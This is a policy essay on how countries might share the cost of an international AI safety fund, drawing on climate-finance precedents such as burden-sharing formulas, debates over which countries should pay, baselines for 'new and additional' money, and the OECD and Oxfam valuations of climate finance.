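Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. This concentration is recent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 analysis of 500 systems, found that companies rapidly increased their share as the machines went from scientific tools to industrial equipment. The companies can afford to contribute. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing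 clusters in 2026, a rate of $3 billion in less than two days.

There are still good reasons to charge states. Treaties bind governments, and governments pay the contributions under the nuclear and ozone treaties. A company can merge, move or go bankrupt, which brings back Page's problem that those responsible may no longer be around to pay. Host governments are also involved, since they tax the companies, use their products and, in the American case, promote them abroad.

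A government that owes a share to other countries can also recover the money from its own developers, for example through a levy on large training runs. That seems better than asking taxpayers in Ohio to pay for risks that a company in California chose to take, although the company may pass some of the levy on to its customers.

It is less clear which state should pay. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 positions and compares where firms have their headquarters with where they operate. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam shows the reverse pattern, since its firms are linked to one position but four are located on its territory. Hosting a firm's headquarters or its operations is not enough by itself to give a government control.

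This matters because, on Page's account, we can hold someone responsible only for actions they were able to control. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is to build a five-gigawatt computing campus and run it with American companies. If an American model trained there causes harm, the US government could say it had no authority over the site, and the Emirati government could say it had none over the model. An agreement could prevent this by requiring one government to pay and letting it recover part of the money from the other.

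### Putting the reasons into a formula

In *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* (2008), Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues turned two of these reasons into an index, which gives each country a percentage of the world's climate costs:

share = a × capacity + (1 − a) × responsibility

Capacity (ability to pay) and responsibility are each a country's percentage of the world total. The weight a ranges from 0, where only responsibility counts, to 1, where only capacity counts. Baer and colleagues set it at 0.5.

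Under this method, a country's capacity is the sum of each resident's income above $7,500 a year, adjusted for differences in prices. This threshold is 25% above a global poverty line of about $16 a day, and income below it is excluded for rich and poor alike. A country's responsibility is its carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels since 1990, minus the emissions from spending below the threshold.

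A country's capacity therefore depends partly on how its income is distributed. They imagine two countries, each with a million people and an average income of $5,000. In Fairland everyone earns exactly that, so the country has no capacity. In Unfairland 99% of people earn $1,000 and the remaining 10,000 people earn $401,000 each. Those 10,000 people give Unfairland a capacity of nearly $4 billion.

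In Baer and colleagues' projections for 2010, the United States had 29.7% of the world's capacity and 36.4% of its responsibility, so its share of the costs came to about 33%. China's share was 5.5%. India had 17% of the world's people and about 5% of its income, but so few Indians earned more than $7,500 that its share was only 0.5%. The same formula applies to every country, so none has to move from one list to another. Baer and colleagues expected China's share to rise to about 15% by 2030 simply because its people were getting richer.

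Page's criticism is that a fixed weight gives a clear answer but no reason for choosing half and half. He prefers to give each principle a separate role: ability to pay exempts the poorest countries, responsibility divides the costs among the rest, and benefit adjusts the result up or down. This is tidier in theory, but someone still has to decide how large the adjustment should be.

For climate, the choice of weight mattered less than one might expect. In the 2010 figures, the American share is between 29.7% and 36.4% for any value of a, and the Chinese share is between 5.2% and 5.8%.

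### Dividing $3 billion among six countries

Suppose the United States, China, Germany, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Barbados had to raise the $3 billion that Guterres has named as the target for a global AI fund. They could split the cost by national income, by share of AI computing power, or by an equal mix of the two.

The example measures income by rounded 2024 gross domestic product at market exchange rates: $29.2 trillion for the United States, $18.7 trillion for China, $4.7 trillion for Germany, $3.9 trillion for India, $540 billion for the UAE and $7 billion for Barbados. Unlike the climate index, it has no threshold.

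Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This covers all AI chips, not only those that train frontier models. Comparable figures for the other four countries are hard to find. Epoch AI described Germany's role as marginal in 2025 and listed very large clusters in the UAE and India as planned. The example uses 1% for each of these three countries and zero for Barbados. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) counts more than 150 countries with no advanced AI computing centre, and Barbados is probably one of them.

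These shares add up to 85%, so the United States pays 72/85 of the money under the computing rule, or about $2.54 billion.

| Country | By income ($m) | By computing power ($m) | Equal mix ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,536 | 2,541 | 2,038 |
| China | 983 | 353 | 668 |
| Germany | 247 | 35 | 141 |
| India | 205 | 35 | 120 |
| UAE | 28 | 35 | 32 |
| Barbados | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

The choice of rule changes the amounts countries pay much more than their ranking. The United States comes first and China second under every rule, and the only change further down is that Germany, India and the UAE tie on computing power, because each is assumed to have 1%. But the United States pays $1 billion more under the computing rule than under the income rule, and China pays almost two-thirds less. Negotiators would therefore have reason to fight over the weight for AI, although it hardly mattered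 for climate. Each 0.1 of weight they shift from income to computing power adds about $100 million to the American bill.

The order changes more if we divide by population. Under the income rule, Americans pay about $4.50 each, Germans $3, Emiratis $2.60, Barbadians $1.30, Chinese people 70 cents and Indians 14 cents. Under the equal mix, Emiratis pay more than Germans. Under the computing rule, Barbados drops from fourth place to last. A Barbadian pays nearly twice as much as a Chinese person under the income rule, which is odd for a rule meant to be about AI, but Barbados is richer per head and the rule doesn't depend on who builds the models.

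The example also depends on some uncertain inputs. If the UAE's planned campus raised its share of computing power to 5%, its bill under the computing rule would be about $170 million, well above Germany's. China's figure depends on what is counted. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, from Epoch AI, puts Chinese companies' share of computing power at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which would cut China's computing bill to about $190 million. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), citing Epoch's data, reports that China has about 18% of the world's chips by number. That share is higher because many of China's chips are less powerful.

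China's computing power is hard to check from outside the country. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A rule that charges countries by computing power would give every government a new reason to undercount it. Income is also hard to measure, but governments usually like to report growth.

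### Who belongs on the list of payers?

Climate negotiators have never adopted a formula like this. They still use the 1992 list of countries expected to pay, and have argued for years over this "contributor base". Deccan Herald's *Climate change funding talks stuck ahead of COP29 summit* points out that China's economy was smaller than Italy's when governments drew up the list. China is now the world's second-largest economy and its largest emitter, and several Gulf states have higher incomes than some of the countries that pay.

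Before the Baku conference in 2024, the European Union wanted China and the rich Gulf states to contribute to the new climate finance goal, and the United States also argued for more contributors. Switzerland and Canada proposed ways to widen the group, according to Dialogue Earth's *Will China assume more responsibility for global climate finance*. Developed countries suggested that the list of contributors should depend on changing capabilities, emissions and national income. CFAS's *Towards a political compromise on the contributor base question within the NCQG* (2024) noted that one draft included the option of an annex naming the countries with financial obligations.

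Seed Daily quoted the view that it is "entirely fair to add new contributing parties" as economies change. If the duty to pay depends on capacity, it should change as capacity changes, so a country should not be exempt in 2024 just because it was poor in 1992.

The opposing case is that climate finance is "an obligation that stems from historical responsibility", says a speaker quoted in Eco-Business' *COP29 stress tests a decades-old justice principle*. On this view, developed countries are asking others to share a debt that they incurred themselves. According to the Third World Network, American negotiators asked others to join but also called the new goal "voluntary", for those that "choose to pay". This weakened their case, because they could hardly fault other countries for refusing a duty that they said did not exist.

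China and the Arab states refused. Zhao Yingmin, the head of China's climate delegation, told S&P Global in November 2024 that China would agree only to voluntary contributions. The Gulf states have similar reasons to resist, according to Chatham House's *What does the COP29 finance agreement mean for the Gulf countries*. They need money to diversify away from oil and to cut their own emissions, and they are very vulnerable to heat and other climate harm.

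Even with objective criteria, whether China should pay depends on whether one looks at the average Chinese person or at the country as a whole. The Center for Global Development describes an analysis by ODI, a British think tank, which compared countries' emissions and incomes per person with those of existing payers. Qatar ranked first among possible new payers, followed by Kuwait, Singapore, the UAE and South Korea. China ranked well below them, but if it joined, ODI's model for dividing the costs would give it a share of about 20% because its population is so large.

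After a long argument, the Baku decision left the old list in place. Eco-Business' *Will China lead on global climate finance within a shifting world order?* observed that the final $300 billion goal reflected hardly any new sources of finance.

### China as a host of frontier AI

A public Chinese statement on who should pay for AI safety is hard to find, so the climate dispute is the best guide to what China might say. It would have some strong arguments. Caney defended China's exemption from strict polluter-pays rules partly because it emitted 4.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in 2006, against 19.3 tonnes in the United States, a ratio of about one to four. For AI computing power built since 2022, Epoch's figures for each country's share imply that the equivalent ratio is about one to thirty.

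China could add that American export controls are one reason its share is so small. It would be strange for the United States to restrict China's supply of chips and then ask it to help pay for the risks of having them. (Under the computing rule, however, the controls also reduce China's bill.)

However, the usual defence based on poverty is weaker for AI. Caney wanted to protect the emissions people need to live decently, such as those from heating a home or cooking. Training a frontier model does not meet a basic need of this kind. A country that can afford to compete at the frontier can also pay something for safety, even if many of its people are still poor. The per-person argument also has a limit, because a population of 1.4 billion does not make a country's dangerous model any less dangerous.

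On balance, China should pay something, but much less than the United States. Under the equal mix in the example, it would pay about a third of the American amount, which seems a reasonable place to start negotiating. The right amount depends on how the grounds are weighted, and the philosophers have not found a way to derive the weights.

The World Internet Conference's largely Chinese contributors already favour common but differentiated responsibilities for AI, so the principle should not stop China from agreeing to pay, but the label "developed" might. An AI agreement could avoid the words "developed" and "developing" and charge countries that host frontier developers or their computing centres. China could then pay without giving up its developing-country status under the climate treaty. It might still refuse, since other governments could cite the payment when they next asked it for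 climate money.

The alternative is to copy the Baku deal and let China contribute voluntarily. That would be easier to agree on and might produce some money quickly. But the United States could then ask for the same terms, and together the two countries account for about 90% of the bill in the example.

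## What does "new and additional" mean?

A country can report its full share of climate finance every year and still spend nothing extra, by moving money within its aid budget. The Hindu gives the example of a donor that cuts healthcare support to pay for solar panels. The donor's climate finance goes up, but its total aid stays the same. Governments put the words "new and additional" in the 1992 climate convention to prevent this, but they set no test for which payments qualify.

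### Why the words are in the treaty

The phrase is older than the convention. *New and additional climate finance contributed in 2018* (Hattle and Nordbo, 2021), a briefing for the aid charity CARE, traces it to 1989, when the UN General Assembly was preparing for the Rio summit on environment and development. The Assembly decided to look for "new and additional financial resources" to help developing countries grow without ruining their environment. Agenda 21, the action plan from the 1992 summit, tied the phrase to incremental costs.

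Poor countries already needed to build schools and clinics, and climate change adds sea walls to the list. If a donor pays for a sea wall by cutting its support for schools, the country has more to do and no more money. It may even end up less safe. The IPCC, the UN's climate science body, warned in 2022 that taking money from development makes people more vulnerable to any given climate shock (quoted in Hattle 2023, *Seeing Double*).

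Rich countries had already promised in 1970 to give 0.7% of their national income as aid every year. The United States and Switzerland do not accept this target, and most of the countries that accept it have missed it. In 2022 only Germany, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached it, according to Hattle. Governments never settled whether money that a donor already owed under the 1970 promise could also count towards the 1992 promise.

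Testing whether money is additional requires a baseline, the level of spending above which a payment counts. *Baseline for trust*, a 2010 briefing from IIED, a research institute in London, reports that developing countries proposed some baselines but donors did not accept them. Donors gave about 0.31% of their combined income as aid in 2009, so a baseline of 0.7% would have required them to more than double their aid before any of it counted as additional. If the baseline had been low enough to satisfy every donor, they could have counted almost everything. Both sides were able to sign because the agreement left the baseline out.

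Südwind-Institut (2012) called the choice of baseline a highly political question and noted that donors' budgets were then under pressure. The European Commission had set a deadline of 2013 for a common definition, according to GSDRC's *Climate finance additionality*, but EU countries still use different ones. In IIED's *How to ensure climate-change finance really is "new and additional"*, Martin Stadelmann, who co-wrote *Baseline for trust*, asked people to imagine the EU promising to cut emissions by 30% without saying whether that meant below 1990 or 2005 levels.

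Some donors later argued that the phrase covered only the first $30 billion, for 2010 to 2012, and not the $100 billion a year that followed. The Copenhagen Accord gives this reading some support, because it applies the words to the $30 billion but not to the $100 billion. But the same paragraph of the Accord opens with a general promise of "new and additional" funding, and the duty in the 1992 convention has no end date. Mitchell, Ritchie and Tahmasebi (2021) conclude in *Is Climate Finance Towards $100 Billion "New and Additional"?* that most countries and observers take the phrase to cover both sums.

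### Eight possible baselines

*Keeping a Big Promise*, a study from soon after the Copenhagen conference, compares eight possible baselines. The criteria include whether a baseline would exclude money that donors had already pledged, whether it would protect other aid, who would gain and lose, and whether governments could realistically agree on it and run it. The study then applies the baselines to the $30 billion and finds that anywhere from 0 to 100% of a donor's pledge could count as additional, depending on the baseline.

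Many of the obvious definitions have a flaw. One, from a UN committee's list that Hattle and Nordbo reproduce, counts only money that goes through new channels, such as the Green Climate Fund. A donor could meet it by cancelling a project of its own and paying the same sum into the fund. Another counts any increase over what a donor spent on climate aid in 2009. This is easy to track, but GSDRC's summary points out that it sets a lower baseline for donors that had done little by then. A third excludes everything that a donor also reports as aid. This would protect aid budgets well, but it would exclude most climate finance, because donors count almost three-quarters of it as aid.

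*Keeping a Big Promise* rates only two of the eight options well. One counts only money from new sources, such as a levy on emissions trading. The proceeds of a new levy were never in the aid budget, so a donor can't have taken them from a clinic, though it could still cut the clinic's funding once the levy starts raising money.

The other is to count only money above the aid a donor was projected to give anyway. This comes closest to what people mean by "additional". But nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and a donor that writes its own projection has a reason to set it low. The study therefore specifies a "pre-defined" level, which the donor can't lower when it reports. *Baseline for trust* recommends projections for the short term and new sources later.

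### One donor, four answers

Suppose a donor has a national income of $2,000 billion. It gave $10 billion in aid in 2009, none of it for climate, and now gives $12 billion, of which $3 billion is for climate. Before it made its climate pledge, its officials had projected that aid would reach $11.5 billion by now. (All these figures are invented.)

For any baseline set on total aid, the calculation is

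additional finance = the smaller of (climate finance) and (total aid − baseline)

and the answer is zero if total aid is below the baseline.

| Baseline | Level | Additional finance |
|---|---|---|
| None: every climate payment counts | none | $3 billion |
| Aid in 2009 | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Projected aid | $11.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| UN target of 0.7% of income | $14 billion | $0 |

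The donor spends the same amounts in all four rows. The rows differ only in how much other aid we think it should have kept up. Its non-climate aid fell from $10 billion in 2009 to $9 billion, so if 2009 is the standard, $1 billion of its climate finance came out of other programmes. But its officials had expected to spend $11.5 billion if there were no climate pledge, and by that standard other programmes are $2.5 billion short.

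Even with a baseline year chosen, the additional sum depends on whether aid is measured in dollars, as a share of income or in inflation-adjusted dollars. If the donor's income was $1,600 billion in 2009, its $10 billion in aid was 0.625% of income. The same share of today's income is $12.5 billion, which is more than the $12 billion the donor gives, so the additional sum drops from $2 billion to nothing. Adjusting for inflation can have the same effect. If prices have risen by 20% since 2009, $12 billion now buys what $10 billion bought then.

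This matters just as much with real figures. The Center for Global Development's *How Much Climate ODA Is New and Additional?* looks only at the kinds of aid that could in principle pay for climate projects, which excludes items such as debt relief and the cost of housing refugees. That aid rose from $103 billion in 2009 to $143 billion in 2021, but stayed at about 0.25% of donors' income. Donors claimed at least $46 billion of climate finance from aid in 2021. Up to $40 billion of it was additional if the baseline is the dollar amount of aid in 2009, but essentially none was if the baseline is aid's share of donors' income that year.

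The think tank's analyst prefers a baseline set as a share of income, because a dollar baseline lets a donor claim credit while giving a shrinking share of its income. A donor could correctly reply that the dollar amount determines how much recipients can spend. But rich countries' economies tend to grow, so a fixed dollar baseline becomes easier to beat each year without any decision to be more generous.

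### What researchers have measured

Mitchell and colleagues, also at the Center for Global Development, asked whether development finance as a whole had grown by as much as donors reported in climate finance, rather than trying to decide which projects were really about climate. They added up aid, payments to development banks and other international bodies, and less generous finance such as export credits. The total rose by $29 billion, from $178 billion in 2009 to $207 billion in 2018. They then added $14.6 billion to the increase for private investment that donors said they had mobilised in 2018, assuming the 2009 figure was zero.

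That makes $43.6 billion of extra money, compared with $78.9 billion of climate finance in the OECD's figures. At least $35.3 billion of the climate finance, or 45%, was therefore not additional.

Mitchell and colleagues call the $43.6 billion an upper limit. It is generous in most respects, because they count the whole increase as if it were for climate, although donors spent $7.5 billion more on refugees inside their own countries and $3.5 billion more on scholarships and other student costs. Leaving out those two items would cut the additional share from 55% to about 41%. The limit is still a good estimate rather than a strict one, because the OECD's total includes what development banks lend, while the $43.6 billion includes only what donors paid into the banks, which can lend more than they receive.

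Donors also differ widely within these totals. Japan reported more than $9 billion of climate finance from its bilateral aid in 2018, though that aid had barely grown since 2009. Its overall development finance rose, almost entirely because of export credits, which mainly benefit Japanese firms. France reported about $4 billion of climate aid, while its bilateral aid had grown by just under $1 billion.

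Hattle and Nordbo used a narrower measure. They took the roughly $30 billion of climate finance that the treaty's 23 paying countries also reported as aid in 2018 and calculated, country by country, how much was above the aid target of 0.7% of national income (6%) and how much was above the country's 2009 aid (46%). The amounts in their table, $1.6 billion and $14.3 billion, are closer to 5% and 48%. All of Germany's $6.4 billion was above its 2009 level, but only $65 million, or 1%, was above the target. All of Norway's $490 million was above the target, but less than half was above its 2009 level, because its aid was already high that year.

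Whether the United States provided additional finance depends on what one counts. In the CARE figures, all of its $816 million was above its 2009 aid level. Mitchell and colleagues found no additional contribution, mainly because their total includes export credits, which had fallen.

Hattle's later study for CARE covered ten years and included less generous public finance in the 2009 comparison. Of the $295 billion that donors reported for 2011 to 2020, 7% was above the 0.7% target and 48% was above the 2009 level. The share above the 2009 level fell from 60% in 2011 to 46% in 2019, then rose to 65% in 2020. Donors hardly increased their climate finance that year, but they gave more aid because of the pandemic, and the method treats that extra aid as room for climate finance. Comparing total aid with a baseline can show whether there was enough new money to cover the climate finance donors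 reported, but not what the new money was for.

The Center for Global Development's *$100 Billion of Climate Finance Provided* has the most recent estimate of this kind. The think tank, this time leaving out refugee costs, found that public development finance grew by $67 billion between 2009 and 2022, and concluded that at least a third of the $100 billion must have come from existing budgets. As a share of donors' income, this finance fell from 0.45% to 0.44%. The think tank also estimated that in 2022 alone, donors switched one in 13 of their existing bilateral projects, by value, to climate aims.

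None of these studies could give a single definitive figure for the additional share. They all find that about half of the money, or somewhat more, passes a lenient test that compares it with the 2009 level in dollars, and that very little passes a strict test.

Donors' own reports are more favorable. More than half of the countries with a duty to pay had adopted a definition that counts all climate finance as new and additional, according to Devex's *Is climate finance diverting from development assistance?* (2020). UNFCCC's *Third biennial communications in accordance with Article 9, paragraph 5* (2025) shows that definitions also varied in the reports governments filed for the end of 2024. Italy counts all of its contributions. Canada counts what exceeds its pre-Copenhagen plans. New Zealand counts NZ$800 million of its NZ$1.3 billion, because it had already budgeted the rest. Luxembourg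 and Sweden count what exceeds their aid commitments, the strictest approach of the five. Some governments said they could not identify new and additional money because there are no rules for doing so.

CARE found in its 2025 review that only eight countries had set climate finance targets beyond 2025, and that only Luxembourg had promised to keep the money additional to aid.

### The case against splitting climate from aid

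Donors reply that climate and development projects overlap so much that separating them makes little sense. Helping a herder in Mongolia plant fodder that can survive extreme weather could count as farming aid or as adaptation. A village that moves its well away from salty groundwater needs the water whether or not climate change caused the salt. Norway treats climate finance as an integral part of its aid. Joe Thwaites of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, said at an event covered by Devex that all development programmes should take account of climate change, so in a sense "everything becomes climate finance". He also saw a need for money aimed specifically at cutting emissions and urgent adaptation.

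Critics of the donors accept much of this. The Center for Global Development agrees that it makes sense to consider climate change in any spending, but objects to changes that are only cosmetic. A donor that designs a new road to survive floods has improved its aid, even if it has spent no extra money.

The overlap is a good reason not to argue over each project, but the total still needs a baseline. In the worked example, one can see that the donor's aid rose by $2 billion without knowing which projects were for climate. The Center for Global Development's *Baselines and ambition*, published before the Baku conference, gave figures for a combined target of this kind, covering climate and development. It also warned that a climate target above $400 billion a year would mean major cuts to other development finance unless more money came from donors' budgets.

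A combined target has a drawback for anyone who thinks rich countries owe climate finance as a debt. Donors choose to give aid, so if the two become one sum, a donor can present the payment of a debt as generosity. Recipients might still accept this if the total were larger and more dependable.

### Could donors relabel aid as AI money?

Governments have never promised that money for AI will be new and additional. The main UN document on the subject, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), sets no baseline and no test of whether a contribution comes on top of aid. It describes the proposed AI fund as "complementary" to other UN funding mechanisms rather than to aid, and it names aid as one possible source of money for the countries with the least AI capacity. Under these proposals, a government that moved $50 million from a vaccination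 programme into an AI fund would get the same credit as one that raised the money from a new tax.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the AI programmes that governments and others have already announced draw on aid budgets. In several cases, according to the same UN document, those who announced the money did not clearly identify its source. A programme under a science ministry may have nothing to do with aid.

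The rest deserves suspicion. Total aid fell by 8.5% in 2024 and by 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record, and will probably fall by another 6.9% in 2026, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026). That would leave aid about 35% lower in 2026 than in 2023. A foreign ministry that starts an AI programme from a budget shrinking this quickly is almost certainly taking the money from something else.

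Governments could relabel aid without lying if they widened the definition of what counts. Britain widened its definition of climate finance in 2023. In *UK is 'halving' its climate finance for developing countries*, Gabbatiss (2026) estimated that £1.7 billion, or 28%, of Britain's new pledge of about £6 billion over three years would not have counted under the old rules. Britain now automatically counts a fixed share of its payments to development banks, and 30% of its humanitarian aid to the countries most vulnerable to climate change. A government could similarly count, say, a tenth of its payments to the World Bank as AI finance because the bank supports digital projects.

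Donors have just as much leeway in how they count individual projects. Many use OECD labels to calculate their climate finance. If climate is a project's main aim, they count all of the project's funding, and if it is a secondary aim, they count between 30% and 100%, depending on the donor. If there were a similar label for AI, a donor could spend $50 million on broadband for rural schools, include a short course on chatbots for teachers, mark AI as a secondary aim, and report between $15 million and $50 million of AI finance.

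The UN's examples show how much existing work would fit such a label. To illustrate the value of non-financial support, the UN describes a German training course for officials, a British health database that 30,000 researchers use, and a telemedicine network in Nepal. It doesn't present these as new contributions, but a donor that had to report an AI total next year could start by counting projects like them.

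A donor could relabel digital aid as AI funding, then count help with using AI as funding for AI safety.

Debt relief and company discounts raise similar problems. The UN suggests that creditors could cancel debts if the borrower spends an equivalent sum on AI. Donors already count debt relief as aid. If the borrower was never going to repay, the creditor gives up very little, while the borrower has to find the money to spend on AI. The UN also suggests that companies could offer computing credits or cheap services in return for access to new markets. Some would have offered discounts anyway to win customers, so the right baseline is a company's usual discount, not its list price.

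### A baseline for an AI fund

Negotiators who wanted AI safety money to be additional would have to write the baseline into the agreement before anyone pledged, because after that every donor would know which definition suited it. The baseline should cover a donor's total aid. If it covered only digital aid, a donor could raise digital aid and cut health aid. The baseline should also be a share of national income, or at least rise with inflation, and the agreement should specify how much of a loan counts.

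Choosing the base year would cause the most trouble. If it were 2025, a donor that had just cut its aid could restore part of it and call the money new. The United States accounted for 70% of that year's fall in aid, so the country that would owe the most as a host of frontier AI would get one of the easiest baselines. If the base year were 2023, many donors could count nothing as new for years and might see no point in joining. An average over several years, such as 2021 to 2025, would be a reasonable compromise and would reduce the effect of any single unusual year.

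Suppose the donor from the earlier example agreed to a baseline of 0.6% of its income, or $12 billion. It then pays $200 million into an AI safety fund, and its total aid, including that payment, comes to $12.1 billion. Only $100 million would count as additional, because the donor must have taken the other $100 million from existing programmes.

The agreement would also need a short list of what counts as safety spending, such as testers' salaries, incident response teams and safety tests in local languages. For projects with several aims, donors should count only the money spent on items on the list, which might be zero for the broadband project.

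Such a baseline would work for the traditional donors but not for China, which does not report its aid to the OECD. For host countries, the other workable option from *Keeping a Big Promise* looks better. A host government could put a levy on large training runs or sales of advanced chips and send the proceeds straight to the fund. This would not require a record of the country's past aid, and China and the United States could follow the same rule. A similar charge on airline tickets has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, an international health agency. The UN's version for AI is a voluntary donation by technology companies of 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. That would also be a new source of money, but the companies could stop paying at any time.

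Even with a levy, a government could cut its ordinary aid by the amount the levy raised, leaving poor countries no better off. Governments that publish aid figures should therefore report their total aid alongside the levy, and someone other than the donors should compare the two. This comparison would also have to be faster than it is for climate finance, where official figures arrive about two years late. If an AI fund waited that long, developers would have replaced the models it was supposed to test before anyone knew whether its money was new.

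## Was the $100 billion target met?

Developed countries missed their $100 billion goal in 2020, when the official total was $83.3 billion, and again in 2021, when it was $89.6 billion. They passed it in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion. The total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

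The goal expired at the end of 2025, and the OECD won't have figures for that year before 2027. NRDC considers it almost certain that developed countries met the goal again. The later $300 billion goal has had a worse start. Gabbatiss found in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (2026) that public pledges fell by more than 70% in 2026.

The charity Oxfam estimates that developed countries' real financial effort in 2024 was between $32.5 billion and $44.5 billion, at most a third of the official total. Oxfam and the OECD differ mainly over how to value a loan and whether to count private money, and Oxfam does not accuse the OECD of miscalculating.

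### What the official figure counts

The OECD adds together four kinds of money. In 2024 governments provided $43.9 billion directly to developing countries, and $57.7 billion came through development banks and climate funds, according to Argus Media's *Rich nations beat $100bn climate finance goal in 2023-4* (2026). Another $30.5 billion was mobilised private finance. The last $4.6 billion was export credits, which are loans, guarantees and insurance that governments offer to help their own companies sell abroad.

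Development banks such as the World Bank raise capital from their member governments, borrow more on financial markets and lend the money out. Developing countries are members too, so the OECD credits developed countries with only part of each bank's lending. The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024* credits them with about 71% of lending by the World Bank's main lending arm but only 29% of lending by the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Most of the credited lending is not taxpayers' money, because the banks borrowed much of it.

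Private investment counts only if a public body took part in the same deal. Suppose a German development bank lends $20 million to a wind farm in Kenya and brings in commercial banks that lend another $30 million (invented figures). The OECD would count the $20 million as public finance and some or all of the $30 million as mobilised. If other public lenders had helped bring in the commercial banks, each public lender could claim only its share of the mobilised money. Investment that follows from a better policy, such as a subsidy for wind power, does not count.

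Private money accounts for all of the growth in 2024. It rose by $7.6 billion, while direct finance from governments fell by $6.3 billion. Excluding private money, the total fell from $109.9 billion to $106.2 billion.

Little of the money reached the poorest countries. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, or 7% of the total, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. Their share of mobilised private finance between 2016 and 2024 was 3%. Private investors need a return, which a solar farm in India can provide by selling electricity for decades but a flood warning system in Malawi cannot.

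An AI safety target that included mobilised money would probably have the same problem. A government could help finance one large data centre in Malaysia, count the private investment it mobilised, and report more "AI finance" than it would cost to run testing institutes across Africa. If private money counts at all, it needs a separate target, so that it can't replace public money for testers and incident response teams.

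### What is a $100 million loan worth?

Public climate finance in 2024 included $68.5 billion in loans and $29.7 billion in grants. The OECD counts both at face value, so a government gets the same credit for lending $100 million as for giving it away, although the borrower has to repay the loan.

The alternative is to count a loan's grant equivalent, the part that the lender in effect gives away:

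grant equivalent = amount lent − present value of repayments

Present value is what a future payment is worth today. At a discount rate of 5%, $105 due in a year is worth $100 now, and a payment due in t years is worth its amount divided by 1.05^t.

For example, a borrower might take a $100 million loan over 20 years at 2% interest. Each year it repays $5 million of the principal, plus interest on what it still owes, so the first payment is $7 million and the last is $5.1 million. The payments total $121 million, but the lender still gives something away because money repaid later is worth less than money today. At a 5% discount rate, the first payment is worth $6.7 million today and the last only $1.9 million. The 20 payments together are worth about $77.4 million today. The grant equivalent is the difference between that and the $100 million lent, or about $22.6 million.

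If the lender charged 5% interest instead, the repayments would be worth $100 million and the grant equivalent would be zero. At 6%, the grant equivalent would be about minus $7.5 million, and the lender would make a profit. Each of the three loans would add $100 million to the official climate total.

The result also depends on the discount rate:

| Discount rate | Grant equivalent of the 2% loan |
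|---|---|
| 3% | $8.5 million |
| 5% | $22.6 million |
| 7% | $33.6 million |
| 9% | $42.3 million |

For aid loans, the OECD sets the discount rate by the borrower's income: 6% for upper-middle-income countries, 7% for lower-middle-income countries and 9% for the poorest. A higher rate for poorer countries makes some sense, because they are more likely to default. But if a donor government can borrow at 3% and the risk of default adds two points, lending costs it 5%, and a discount rate above that makes the loan look more generous than it is. The campaign group Publish What You Fund warns in *Giving credit where credit's due* that setting the rate too high gives donors a lasting incentive to lend rather than give grants.

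Some real loans have a grant equivalent near or below zero. In 2017 France lent the Ecuadorian port of Guayaquil $118.6 million for a cable car across the river, and counted the loan as climate finance. Under early plans, the city would pay 5.88% interest over 20 years, which would earn France about $76 million, according to a Reuters investigation published in Frontline. Neither side has disclosed the final rate. On the planned terms, the grant equivalent at a 5% discount rate would be negative. The French development agency replied that it had checked the risk of financial stress before approving the loan, and that the city owns the cable car.

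### How Oxfam recalculates the total

In *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026), Oxfam starts from the OECD's database of climate-related projects rather than governments' own reports to the UN, which lack the details it needs.

Oxfam first discounts each project according to how much of it is about climate. If climate is a project's main aim, Oxfam counts 85% of the money in its low estimate and up to 100% in its high one. If climate is a secondary aim, it usually counts 30% in the low estimate and up to 50% in the high one. If a donor applies a percentage below these upper limits, the high estimate uses the donor's figure. Development banks report only the climate part of their projects, so Oxfam doesn't apply this discount to their amounts.

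A country's total can depend heavily on how much of each project's funding it counts as climate finance. Nearly all of Japan's climate projects in 2017 had climate as a secondary aim, and Japan counted its loans for them in full. If it had counted 40%, as the EU institutions did, its total would have fallen from $6.1 billion to $2.5 billion, according to Development Initiatives' *Wealthy countries may be contributing less to global climate finance*.

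Oxfam then converts what is left into grant equivalents. Grants count in full. It discounts loan repayments at a rate close to what each lender pays to borrow, plus up to three percentage points for the risk that the borrower won't repay. Export credits, guarantees, shares in companies and mobilised private finance count as zero.

Suppose the $100 million loan from the example pays for a road, with climate as a secondary aim. Oxfam would count $30–50 million of it as climate finance. At a 5% discount rate, 22.6% of that is a gift, or roughly $7–11 million.

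For all the money in 2024, the results were as follows:

| Channel | OECD ($bn) | Oxfam ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from governments | 43.9 | 18.9–28.0 |
| Development banks | 50.5 | 9.9–11.3 |
| Climate funds and other international bodies | 7.2 | 4.0–5.4 |
| Export credits | 4.6 | 0 |
| Mobilised private finance | 30.5 | 0 |
| Total | 136.7 | 32.7–44.7 |

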